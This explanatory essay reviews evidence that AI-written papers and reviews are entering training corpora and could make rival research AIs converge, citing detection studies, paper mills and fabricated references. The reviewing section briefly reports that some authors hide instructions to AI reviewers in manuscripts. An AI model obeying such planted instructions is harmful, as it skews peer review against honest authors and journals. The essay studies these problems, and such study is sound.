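# AI-written scientific papers as training data for competing AI systems

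## How a paper written by one AI can end up training another

Language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now help write many scientific papers and many of the reviews that journals and conferences use to select them. Developers also train new models on scientific papers, so one company's model can learn from text that a competitor's model wrote. One worry is that AI systems doing research will grow more alike in how they approach problems and which questions they favor, even when rival companies build them. Getting the same answer from three such systems would then be weaker confirmation than it seems.

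### Models, corpora and research AIs

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as statistical systems that draw their patterns from extremely large datasets. The text a model learns from is called its training corpus.

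The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a series of stages. Developers first collect the corpus and remove duplicates and unwanted material. The next stage, pretraining, is the largest and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The model predicts text from the corpus, and an algorithm uses its errors to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by showing it examples of good answers, or by rewarding it for answers that people rate highly or that a program confirms are correct, such as the answer to a sum.

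Pretraining mostly leaves a model with a set of tendencies. If nearly every introduction in a field names the same obstacle, a model trained on those introductions will tend to name it too. Researchers call the way a problem is presented its framing, meaning what counts as the gap in knowledge, which explanations are considered, and what would count as an answer. Priorities are the questions and methods people choose when they can't pursue them all.

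A research AI, often called an "AI scientist" in the literature, does part of the work of research, such as choosing questions, forming hypotheses, running analyses, or writing and reviewing papers. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) list the usual parts: a language model, a search tool for published papers, a way to run code, a memory, and often several copies of the model in different roles, including a critic. They argue that the parts around the model do little to widen its range of ideas, because a critic can only re-rank candidates the model has already produced. They also cite an experiment in which the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in task success and the surrounding software for 1.5%. The experiment measured competence rather than framing, but it suggests that whatever the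 model absorbed in training will show in the finished system.

### The path of one paper

Nobody has yet traced a real paper through the whole process. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and found good evidence for individual steps, but no case in which a particular AI-assisted paper or review entered a known corpus, changed a named later system, and through that system altered another paper or decision. The paper in the example below is therefore invented.

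A laboratory has measured a new solid electrolyte, the layer that lithium ions cross inside a battery. The researchers give their measurements to developer A's model and ask it to draft a paper. The draft opens by stating that the main obstacle in the field is low conductivity, meaning that ions move too slowly through the known solids. Bisht and colleagues, discussing these materials, point out that one could equally start from the unstable contact between electrolyte and electrode, or from the difficulty of manufacture. The researchers correct two figures and leave the introduction alone, so the model has supplied some of the paper's content as well as its wording.

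A conference sends the manuscript to a reviewer, who pastes it into developer B's model and asks for a critique. (Some conferences restrict this, while others, such as AAAI, have tried AI reviews in their official process.) In the resulting report, the reviewer asks for comparisons with two familiar electrolytes and a better conductivity figure. The authors make these changes, and the draft's emphasis is now stronger.

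Our invented laboratory posts its paper on a public repository. The largest for preprints, arXiv, allows the use of AI if authors disclose it and the work is of scientific interest. The Insider (2026) reported that arXiv received 40,363 manuscripts in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that since October it has limited each author to two submissions a month. The limit slows the most prolific authors but doesn't affect the laboratory, which has only one paper to post.

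Developer C then collects it. Most companies reveal little about this step, but the Allen Institute for AI documents its models in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute's crawler gathered 238 million PDFs, chiefly from academic sites and paper repositories. Filtering left 108 million. The paper describes filters for language, spam, duplicates, personal data, and pages made up largely of tables or numbers, but none for whether a person or a machine wrote the text. The collection stops at December 2024, about a year before the model came out, so the process is slow.

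About a year later, another laboratory asks C's research AI for a promising project on solid electrolytes. The AI proposes changing the composition of the same family of materials to raise conductivity.

The story does not establish that A's model has set the agenda for C's. People were writing about conductivity long before any machine did, and C's research AI might have made the same proposal had the paper never existed. One document among a hundred million will rarely matter much. Any effect should come from thousands of papers that lean the same way because thousands of laboratories drafted them with the same few models. A clean test would be to train C's model twice, with and without those papers, and compare the proposals. But developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so researchers run such comparisons on small models or not at all.

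At least the first step, writing the paper, can go further than in the invented case. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generated an entire manuscript that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. The team had decided beforehand to withdraw all its AI-generated submissions after review, regardless of the outcome.

### Training on papers, reading them, and copying another model

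A research AI can pick up a framing from another model in three ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

When a developer trains a model on scientific literature that includes an AI-written paper, the paper can influence the model's weights and, through them, its answers. That influence is hard to trace to any one document, and a correction published later has no effect on the model until the developer trains it again.

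Reading a paper during a task does not change a model's weights. Most research AIs search for papers before they answer, and the text they find becomes part of their input for that task only. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) gives the example of ego depletion, the psychological claim that self-control runs down with use. A research AI that finds only the earlier, favourable studies would treat the effect as a sound basis for new work. If it also finds the large multi-laboratory replication of 2016, which found little support for the effect, it has reason to doubt that basis. A better search index can fix this problem the same day. Because training and search draw on the same papers, an experiment can separate their effects only if the AIs' search is switched off.

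Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model directly on the outputs of a "teacher" model, does not require a published paper. Developers commonly do this on purpose. To prepare training text for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write out worked reasoning, and had Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrite mathematical web pages. If Olmo 3 turns out to reason like those models, distillation could explain the similarity without any influence from the scientific literature. Studies that find similarities between rival models need to account for this possibility.

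### The argument in five premises

The worry comes down to the following argument.

1. Much of the scientific literature, and much of the reviewing that sorts it, is machine-written in ways that go beyond wording.
2. This text enters the training of rival developers' models.
3. Models take over framing and priorities from it.
4. What they take over is common to the rivals, and adds to the likeness they would have anyway.
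5. Nothing downstream, such as experiment, replication or the cleaning of data, removes it.

If all five hold, agreement among competing research AIs is weaker evidence than the number of systems suggests, and competition between them is a weaker check on a skewed research agenda.

AI systems trained on the same papers can come to share both conclusions and research priorities. Suppose four research AIs all name the same cause for a battery's failure. Their agreement would be impressive if each had reached that conclusion separately. If all four learned from the same papers that this is the usual cause, their agreement is closer to one opinion counted four times, though how much closer depends on how one measures independence. Shared priorities can make research lopsided even when every answer is right. All four systems might give sound advice on conductivity, for example, but never suggest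 work on manufacturing. One normally hopes that a competitor will take up what the others neglect, but competitors with the same priorities will not.

The opening premise requires that the AI contribute to the paper "beyond wording". A chemist who asks a model to fix the grammar publishes machine-written sentences, but the framing is still human. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) applied two detection methods to arXiv papers and found a substantial rise in machine-generated content in both review articles and other papers. Detectors examine only the text, however, so they cannot identify who thought of the research question.

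The second premise is hard to check from outside. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) reviews the published documentation of prominent models and finds that their sources overlap heavily. It also finds that documents issued after 2023 no longer give specific information about training data.

At least one controlled experiment has tested inheritance, using reviews rather than papers. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on conference reviews, had it write new ones, and trained successors on varying mixtures of the two. When the new training reviews were all generated rather than all official, the successor's separate reviews of the same paper were about 11% more similar to one another. This effect is modest. The generated reviews also came from the model's own predecessor, so the experiment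 doesn't show what happens when a model trains on a rival's output.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because research AIs would resemble one another even if no machine had ever written a paper. They learn from the same human literature, which has its own slants. Chauhan roughly estimates that if published psychology papers present about 92% of their hypotheses as successful, and only about 36% of studies hold up when repeated, the record overstates success by 56 percentage points. Every developer's model can inherit that bias. Bisht and colleagues gave hypothesis-writing tasks to 12 leading models from four providers and found that the answers converged in meaning, but such a result does not show what caused the similarity. The cause matters in practice because, if only this premise fails, removing machine-written papers from training corpora would not make the systems more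 independent, though their agreement may still deserve less weight.

How well the fifth premise holds will depend on the field. Bisht and colleagues note that proof-checking software accepts or rejects a proof within seconds, while an attempt to synthesise a material can take months and give a result that needs interpreting. Errors should therefore survive longer in materials science than in mathematics. A proof checker won't correct skewed priorities, though, because it can't judge whether a theorem was worth proving.

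### Where the worry came from

Computer scientists have studied model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on model-written text. They have mostly considered a developer whose model learns from its own earlier output. Vu and colleagues asked what happens when several developers' models learn from each other's output.

The other part came from the social study of science. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature*, the anthropologist Messeri and the psychologist Crockett (2024) sorted scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. An Oracle digests the literature and suggests hypotheses, a Surrogate stands in for data that are hard to collect, such as data from human participants, a Quant analyses large datasets, and an Arbiter judges papers. They warned that success in these roles could produce scientific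 monocultures, by analogy with farming, where a single crop is efficient to grow but a single pest can ruin it.

Messeri and Crockett distinguish a monoculture of knowing, in which the questions and methods that suit AI tools crowd out others, from a monoculture of knowers, in which one standpoint is mistaken for a neutral view. Their precedent for the first is social science's move to online studies, where questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour because they are easy to run on the internet. They link this monoculture to an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are searching all the testable hypotheses when they are searching only those that AI tools can test.

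They were arguing about a risk, with few measurements of AI's effects to support them. Some measurements have followed. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others. AI adoption was also associated with a fairly small contraction (4.63%) in the range of topics studied, though this association does not show that AI caused the contraction.

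Messeri and Crockett's mechanism also differs somewhat from the one in the five premises. People trust AI tools and find them cheap, so they choose work that the tools do well. Messeri and Crockett mention training on the output of earlier models in only one sentence, as something that could make errors harder to trace. The monoculture they describe could arise even if training corpora contained no machine-written text.

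More recent papers combine the two concerns. Bisht and colleagues expect the narrowing of models' ideas to compound as AI-assisted papers fill later corpora, and Jimenez and colleagues warn that systems with the same corpora may converge on the same methods and reward the same outputs. Jimenez and colleagues still favour building AI scientists, because AI scientists can search far more candidate theories than people can. They may well be right about the number of theories, but whether the range also widens depends on how much the systems differ.

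## How much of the literature and its reviewing is machine-written

Estimates of the share of recent papers with text that a language model wrote or edited range from about one in eight to nearly nine in ten, even among biomedical papers from the same year. A count alone can't show whether the opening premise is true, because the premise is about content as well as wording.

### Four degrees of machine authorship

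The useful question about any paper is what the machine decided.

In a polished paper, a person wrote the text and a model improved the wording, perhaps by correcting the grammar or translating from Korean. The question, data and argument came from the authors. The line between wording and content is not entirely sharp, though, because a model that changes "may contribute to" to "plays a pivotal role in" has also changed the claim.

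In a drafted paper, the model writes paragraphs from the authors' results or rough notes. It also determines much of the argument, including the problem named in the introduction, the earlier work the paper responds to, and the explanation that comes first in the discussion. Authors can change any of this, but only if they notice it. The invented paper on solid electrolytes, whose introduction the researchers left unchanged, was a drafted paper.

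In an end-to-end study, the model also runs the analysis and picks the question, usually within a field or from a list of problems people have given it. The data still come from real measurements or program runs.

In a fabricated study, the data are also invented, or the research never took place. A model can fabricate a study, but so can a person with a template, and paper mills (businesses that produce and sell papers and authorships) were doing this long before ChatGPT.

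A later model trained on a paper that AI only polished learns mostly a person's framing, expressed in the AI's vocabulary. The papers that could pass on an AI's framing are those that AI drafted and those that report studies AI carried out from start to finish.

### Estimating a share from vocabulary

It is hard to tell whether a model wrote a single sentence, but models overuse certain words, so the evidence is much better across thousands of papers.

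Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, used a mixture estimate to work out the proportions of human and machine text in a collection of papers. *New Study* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, explains how the team obtained its samples. They took paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT, had a model reduce each one to an outline, and then had it write a full paragraph from that outline. By comparing the human and machine versions of the same content, they could measure how much more often the machine versions used words such as "pivotal" and "intricate". They then looked for the blend of the two that best reproduced the word frequencies in newer papers.

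Suppose a word occurs in 2% of human abstracts and 22% of machine-written ones. If it occurs in 6% of this year's abstracts, the best guess from that word alone is that a fifth of them are machine-written, since 6 is a fifth of the way from 2 to 22. The real calculation combined many words across 1,121,912 preprints and journal papers. The estimated machine-written share by September 2024 was about 22% for computer-science abstracts on arXiv and about 9% for journals in the Nature portfolio.

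The result of a mixture study depends on its machine-written samples, because a different model or prompt uses different words more often. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, cite two such studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024. One arrived at 35% and the other at 18%.

Counting marker words avoids the need for machine samples. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched the full text of journal articles in Dimensions, a database covering all disciplines. The method has four steps:

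1. Choose words that models are known to favour, such as "crucial" and "additionally".
2. Count the articles that contain them in each year.
3. Find the fastest yearly growth before 2023, and project the 2022 count forward at that rate.
4. Treat any articles above the projection as a surplus that language models probably explain.

In 2024, 1,580,170 articles contained at least two words from a list of eight, compared with a projection of 848,699. The surplus of about 731,000 is roughly 12% of that year's articles. As a check, Gray ran the same calculation on "red", "blue" and "yellow", which models would not be expected to overuse, and found almost no surplus.

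Gray also had to avoid words that had become well known as signs of machine writing. After the first studies of this kind appeared in March and April 2024, authors quickly stopped using several of the words those studies had publicised, while the use of less famous ones kept rising. Even with a better list, the method gives a minimum, because it doesn't count model-edited papers that contain fewer than two of the eight words.

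Holzwarth and colleagues found a way to get from a minimum to an estimate. They worked with 1,194,287 papers from PubMed Central, an archive of open-access biomedical research, and a list of 379 marker words. Let *q* be the share of papers that contain a given word, *h* the share that would contain it if people wrote everything, and *m* the share among papers that a model helped to write. If β is the proportion of papers with such help, then

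*q* = (1 − β)*h* + β*m*, and so β = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*).

Extending the 2018 to 2022 trend forward gives *h*. The value of *m* is unknown, but it can't exceed 1, so setting it to 1 gives the smallest β that fits the data. For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against 33% expected from the trend. Dividing the difference, 0.17, by 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 gives a β of about 0.25, so at least 25% of the abstracts were written or edited with a model.

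The team then counted papers containing any of a large set of words, instead of a single word. If the set is large enough, almost every paper written with a model's help will contain at least one of them, so *m* is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true value. By this method, 52% of the papers from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025 showed signs of a model's help, including 89% of those from December 2025.

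These figures come from a drop in the fairly small share of papers that contain none of the listed words. With the list the team used to compare countries, that share fell from 17% in 2022 to 5% in 2025. It would also fall if human authors had simply picked up the words from their reading, and the formula would then count those authors as AI users. Authors who deliberately avoid the words lower the estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues expect both effects to be smaller than that of direct editing. In a test on simulated papers, they recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but the simulation took the human word frequencies as known, so it did not test the extension of the trend to 2025.

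The formula also relies on the assumption that people who use models would otherwise have written like everyone else. Authors outside English-speaking countries used the marker words less before 2023 and use models more now, which probably makes the combined figure somewhat too high. It is unlikely to be far off, since over 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used AI for help with writing, and people may well under-report this.

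### Classifying passages

A passage classifier labels each passage separately instead of estimating the machine-written share of a whole collection. Most of these studies use Pangram, a commercial classifier. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, describes how its makers train it. They start with text that must be human because it predates the models, and have a model imitate it. To illustrate this with economics papers, Goldsmith-Pinkham gave a model the title, section name and first 60 words of a passage, and asked for roughly 550 more. A neural network learns to distinguish the human passages from the imitations. The makers then test it on new human text, add the examples it got wrong to the training data, and train it again. They set the threshold high so that the classifier rarely labels human text as machine-written, which means it misses some machine text.

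In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, the biologist Richard She applied the detector Pangram to papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals, leaving out their methods sections. It flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021. To see what it would miss, he removed the abstract, introduction or discussion from ten human-written papers and had models write replacements. Pangram caught every replacement by three of the models. It fully recognised 7 of 10 abstracts, 8 of 10 introductions and 9 of 10 discussions written by a newly released version of ChatGPT. He found almost no AI-written passages in papers published from 2022 to 2024, but 12.4% of the papers from 2025 had at least one.

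These tests show that Pangram detects sections that a model wrote from scratch, but not how it classifies human paragraphs that a model has tidied up, which are probably the most common case.

### Why 89% and 12.4% can both be right

The two biomedical figures differ by a factor of seven, and several things contribute.

The most important difference is the amount of text each method assesses. Holzwarth and colleagues can count a paper because a model edited one sentence and added the word "crucial", whereas Pangram classifies a few hundred words at a time. When Holzwarth and colleagues applied their method to random 255-word passages, their estimate for December 2025 fell from 89% of papers to 40% of passages. A typical paper therefore seems to contain some passages influenced by a model and others that no model has touched.

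The journals differ too. PubMed Central includes very large journals such as *Scientific Reports*, while the 13 titles in the other sample include *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, where She found hardly any AI-written text. The few passages found there were nearly always in the closing parts of a paper, such as the limitations. Two journals that each published over 1,000 papers in the sample had the most positive cases.

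Timing and revision also matter. Biomedical papers often appear a year or more after they are written, and editors and co-authors rework the text in the meantime. The American Association for Cancer Research ran Pangram on 7,177 manuscripts submitted to its journals in the first half of 2025, and Pangram flagged the abstracts of 36% of them. These were different journals, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much machine text is either never published or no longer recognizable as machine-written by the time it is.

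Light editing probably explains the rest of the gap. Pangram found almost no machine-written text in papers from 2024, while even Gray's cautious count gives 12% for that year.

Classifiers can give higher numbers than mixture estimates. Antoniak and Yanai Elazar ran a mixture estimate and the classifier Pangram on the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers. For computer science in 2025, the mixture estimate was 28.2% for review papers, including surveys and position papers, and 18.9% for the rest. Pangram gave 43.3% and 23.3%.

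The mixture figures needed correcting first. The method had classified 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers in computer science from 2020 to 2022 as machine-generated, although almost all of them predate ChatGPT. Review papers apparently already read somewhat like language-model text. The correction subtracts the false-positive rate and rescales the remainder to account for missed cases. Pangram produced no false positives on the older papers.

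Estimates based on abstracts also overstate how many papers are machine-written. Antoniak and Elazar obtained the full text of 430 computer-science papers whose abstracts Pangram had flagged, and Pangram classed only 57.9% of the full texts as machine-generated. In the others, a model may have written little more than the abstract. Based on full text, the shares for 2025 drop to 26% of review papers and 16% of other papers.

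In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, citing the amount of machine-generated material among them. A larger share of reviews than of ordinary research papers is machine-generated, but research papers are so much more numerous that Antoniak and Elazar estimate 26,801 machine-generated ones against 4,783 machine-generated reviews. A review may still affect framing more than a research paper does, since reviews describe what a field regards as settled and what it regards as open.

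Economics is closer to computer science than to the leading biomedical journals in its share of AI-written text. Goldsmith-Pinkham found at least one AI-written passage of about 300 words in nearly half of recent economics papers on arXiv, and in about a quarter of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a prominent American institute. Both shares were close to zero in 2022, and most of the growth came from 2025 onwards.

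| Study | Text examined | Method | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Computer-science abstracts on arXiv, September 2024 | Mixture estimate | About 22% |
| Gray | Full articles, all fields, 2024 | Marker words | About 12%, as a minimum |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers, December 2025 | Set of marker words | 89% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Random 255-word passages, December 2025 | Set of marker words | 40% |
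| She | Papers in 13 biomedical journals, 2025 | Passage classifier | 12.4% |
| Antoniak | Full computer-science papers on arXiv, 2025 | Classifier | 26% of reviews, 16% of others |
| Goldsmith-Pinkham | Recent economics papers on arXiv | Passage classifier | Nearly 50% |

### More papers, and a weaker signal of quality

Authors who start using language models also seem to publish more. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed authors on three preprint servers from 2018 to mid-2024. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that showed statistical signs of AI, and compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who had not adopted. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

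Part of this effect may be an artifact of detection, because an author in a busy period posts more papers, and each one is another chance for the detector to register an adoption. The authors acknowledge that people who chose to use AI may already have differed from those who didn't. If the effect is even partly real, AI-assisted papers will make up a growing share of whatever a developer collects, because there are more of them.

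Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether complex prose still indicates good work. Among papers without signs of AI, those with longer sentences and longer words were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to do so. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. A developer who selects training text for its polish would therefore not be selecting for quality, at least among AI-assisted papers.

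Their findings about citations are the nearest thing in these data to evidence that AI influences more than wording, because the choice of references is part of a paper's content. After adopting AI, authors became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and slightly less cited. References became more varied, contrary to the expectation that models push every author towards the same canon. Other researchers have linked AI use to a narrower range of topics, but both findings could be true, since an author can cite more widely while working on a more popular question.

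### Studies that a model carries through

Papers written entirely by a model are still rare in good journals. Among 5,077 biomedical papers, six had text that appeared to be entirely machine-generated, and none of the six disclosed it. Of 18 other papers that the senior authors on those six published in 2025, only two were fully human-written, which suggests that heavy use is a habit of particular laboratories. Even when a model wrote the whole text, people may have done all the experiments.

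The AI Scientist, which *Nature* featured in 2026, is a clearer case. It came up with the research idea and wrote and ran the code for the experiments, and its manuscript passed review at a workshop. Counts of published work don't include its withdrawn submissions.

The change has been faster in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, equal to a little under 2% of arXiv's total submissions for September. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. People therefore set the questions, and the model supplied the arguments and the text. The collection reflects human priorities more than a paper for which the AI Scientist picked its own topic.

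### Paper mills and public health data

Paper mills make money by producing manuscripts quickly, traditionally from templates with gaps for the name of a gene, a cancer or a drug. Large public health datasets have given them another method, because real data are free and make a paper more credible.

The best-documented example is NHANES, a long-running American survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Its latest release has more than 700 variables, and free software can download them directly into an analysis program. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how a mill can set the variables against each other in a grid and look for statistically significant pairs, without a hypothesis. Each significant pair becomes a paper claiming that a factor is associated with a disease. If a pair just misses significance,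 the mill can try again with other survey years or only with people over 60.

If none of 700 variables had anything to do with depression, testing each one at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 35 significant results by chance.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that used NHANES data to link a single factor to a single condition. They found an average of 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a different statistically significant link or a new analysis of an old one. When the team applied a standard correction for multiple testing across all 28, the results of 15 were no longer statistically significant. The team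 also looked at 14 papers on one index of inflammation and found that ten used only some of the available survey years, mostly without giving a reason.

Other datasets have followed. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined 36 datasets. For each one, they fitted a forecasting model to the number of papers published from 2014 to 2022 and compared its predictions with later counts. For nine datasets, the number of papers rose well above the forecast. Papers using those nine increased from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast. Their titles also became more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, an American public health database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%.

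Neither study establishes that a language model wrote any particular paper. Both teams infer AI's role from the timing and from how easily the work can be automated, but the timing is an imperfect fit, since almost all of the 33 NHANES papers from 2022 came out before ChatGPT. For training, though, the papers' sameness may matter more than who or what wrote them. Thousands of papers testing whether one index predicts one disease present medicine as a series of single causes. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, report that PLOS and Frontiers have reacted by no longer considering studies based on NHANES alone.

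In cancer research, most of the growth in suspected paper-mill papers came before ChatGPT. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a classifier on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill products and an equal number of presumably genuine papers. They ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 (9.87%). The yearly share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s, and the number of flagged papers peaked in 2022.

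The flag means only that a title and abstract resemble those of known mill products. In testing, the classifier caught 87% of mill papers and wrongly flagged 4% of genuine ones. If one cancer paper in ten came from a mill, about 30% of the flagged papers would be genuine. The genuine examples came largely from elite journals and from Scandinavian, Finnish and Taiwanese institutions, so the classifier might partly be detecting a style of English, although tests produced few false alarms. The slight decline since 2022 could be because publishers are catching more fakes, the database does not yet list all recent papers, or mills have replaced their old templates with language models, whose output this classifier was not trained to recognise.

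*Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the research-integrity investigator James Heathers found the same few mistakes in about 200 papers, all concerning patient data. They include "Kolmogorovor", a misspelling of the mathematician Kolmogorov's name, and a reference to "5 mL gel-containing biochemistry tubes". Heathers suspects that a paper mill sold variants of a single paper. An AI developer's software for removing duplicates might miss these variants, since it typically looks for nearly identical documents.

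### References to papers that do not exist

Language models asked for sources sometimes invent them, with plausible authors and titles. These references are useful to researchers because they are hard to explain as the result of a model only polishing an author's text. Correcting grammar doesn't involve adding citations, and an author who had tried to read the source would have found that it didn't exist.

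Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for fabricated references, using AI to distinguish them from badly formatted ones. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, with the steepest increase starting in mid-2024. Topaz calls the findings conservative.

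One in 277 is well under 1% of papers. That figure includes only papers in which a model invented a reference and nobody checked, so models must have drafted many more without leaving such errors. More worryingly, Rock-Torcivia reports that journals had retracted or corrected just 1.6% of the affected papers, and none of those retractions or corrections concerned the false references. The affected papers included 79 systematic reviews, which doctors and guideline committees use to decide on treatments. Almost all of the affected papers still look sound to anyone collecting training text.

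### Reviews written with AI

Reviewers took up language models about as early as authors did. Gray cites researchers who found that some common adjectives appeared ten to thirty times as often in 2023 conference reviews as in earlier years. They saw no such change in reviews for the Nature portfolio of journals. She also cites an analysis in which the estimated share of machine-written reviews jumped as the deadline approached, so convenience presumably explains a good part of reviewers' use of language models.

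More recent figures come from the management journal *Organization Science*. *Штучний інтелект непомітно переписує наукову літературу*, highload.tech's Ukrainian summary of a report in *Nature*, describes a study of nearly 7,000 abstracts and about 8,000 reviews that the journal received between January 2021 and February 2026. One in three reviews showed traces of AI. Submissions had risen by 42% since ChatGPT came out, mainly because of AI, which gives reviewers more to read and a stronger reason to seek help. A single journal can't represent all of science, and traces of AI in a review may again come only from correcting the English.

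Latona and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews raise papers' scores and their chances of acceptance, in a 2024 study, *The AI Review Lottery*, cited by Antoniak and Elazar. AI use in reviewing can therefore affect which papers get published, and developers can also use the reviews themselves as training data.

Presentation also affects AI reviewers more than it should. In controlled studies that Wang and colleagues surveyed, AI reviewers judged manuscripts differently after changes that left the scientific evidence the same. Authors can also revise a draft repeatedly until an AI reviewer gives it a better score. Some have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts.

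AI reviewers may favour AI-written papers if the models used for writing and reviewing favour the same style of presentation, and an author who revises using a model's feedback moves the paper towards that style. But Wang and colleagues point out that a higher score for the same content may simply reflect clearer writing. A proper test would give AI reviewers human-written and machine-written versions of one study that independent readers had judged equally clear. The reviewers at ICLR 2024, who must have included many people working without AI, did not generally favour machine-polished papers. They gave AI-assisted papers lower scores when the prose was more elaborate.

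In response, ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, issued AI policies for 2026, and other conferences and journals have added submission limits, detection software and disclosure requirements. highload.tech reports that digital watermarks, hidden marks that reveal the use of AI, helped one conference reject 497 submissions. Disclosure, which depends on honesty, has worked less well. Authors declared AI use in only 9% of submissions to the cancer association whose manuscripts Pangram screened, while the classifier flagged the abstracts of four times as many. Wang and colleagues found that the rules are much better documented than how people behave under them.

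### The case that it is only language help

Perhaps most of this is translation and proofreading, and the ideas are still human. A good deal of evidence supports that view. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that models helped with 72% of the 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, compared with 37% from countries where most are. The figure was 85% for South Korea and 28% for the United Kingdom. In one survey of 5,229 researchers, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and only 8% to write a first draft. Help with English is a real gain for scientists who have had to compete in a second language for their entire careers, and it gives no reason to suspect the science.

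Gray told a Chinese science newspaper that current tools cannot distinguish text that a model generated from text that it only polished, because both end up with the same features (王, 2026, *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*). Nobody can therefore use the 89% figure to determine whether machines are shaping biomedical ideas.

In passages of equal length from December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. Authors use the discussion to say what their results mean and what should be studied next. If models do more there than fix the grammar, they are working on the part of the paper that frames its results. The difference may also arise because methods sections consist largely of stock phrases that need little help in any language. Kobak, one of Holzwarth's co-authors, has a similar concern about the framing in introductions.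 He told the same newspaper that using models to write or revise introductions could distort the prevailing view in a field, and that any bias in the models would spread through the literature.

Among 816 researchers surveyed in late 2023 and early 2024, half had used a model to fix grammar or rephrase text, but 21% had used one to draft paragraphs from their ideas. Since then, models have become more capable and people have become more willing to rely on them. At *Organization Science*, the number of papers with more than 70% machine-generated text more than doubled between early 2024 and February 2026.

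The opening premise therefore holds for wording. For content, the passage classifiers are a better guide to scale than the word counts, and they suggest a minority of papers, small in the leading biomedical journals and much larger in computer science and economics. Even that may be an overestimate, because a model can rewrite a passage heavily without changing its point. To find out, researchers would need authors' notes, their prompts and the model's first draft, which are rarely published. They could then check whether the obstacle named in a paper's introduction was already in the notes or first appeared in the draft.

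## How papers, reviews and citations enter training

A machine-drafted paper can influence a later model only if a developer trains on it, usually by adding the paper's text to the corpus the model learns to predict. Some researchers also use citation counts and review scores to teach a model which papers are better, which passes on priorities more directly.

### Scientific text in open corpora

The best evidence comes from developers who publish their training data. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 on 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Academic PDFs supplied 13.6% of the tokens, and a separate set of arXiv papers supplied another 0.9%. Most of the rest was web pages and computer code. The PDFs presumably include theses, reports and lecture notes as well as papers.

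This is a much larger share than in the institute's previous model, OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 58.6 billion tokens of academic papers from peS2o, a cleaned collection of open-access research. They made up 1.5% of a corpus of about 3.9 trillion tokens, not counting a smaller set from arXiv.

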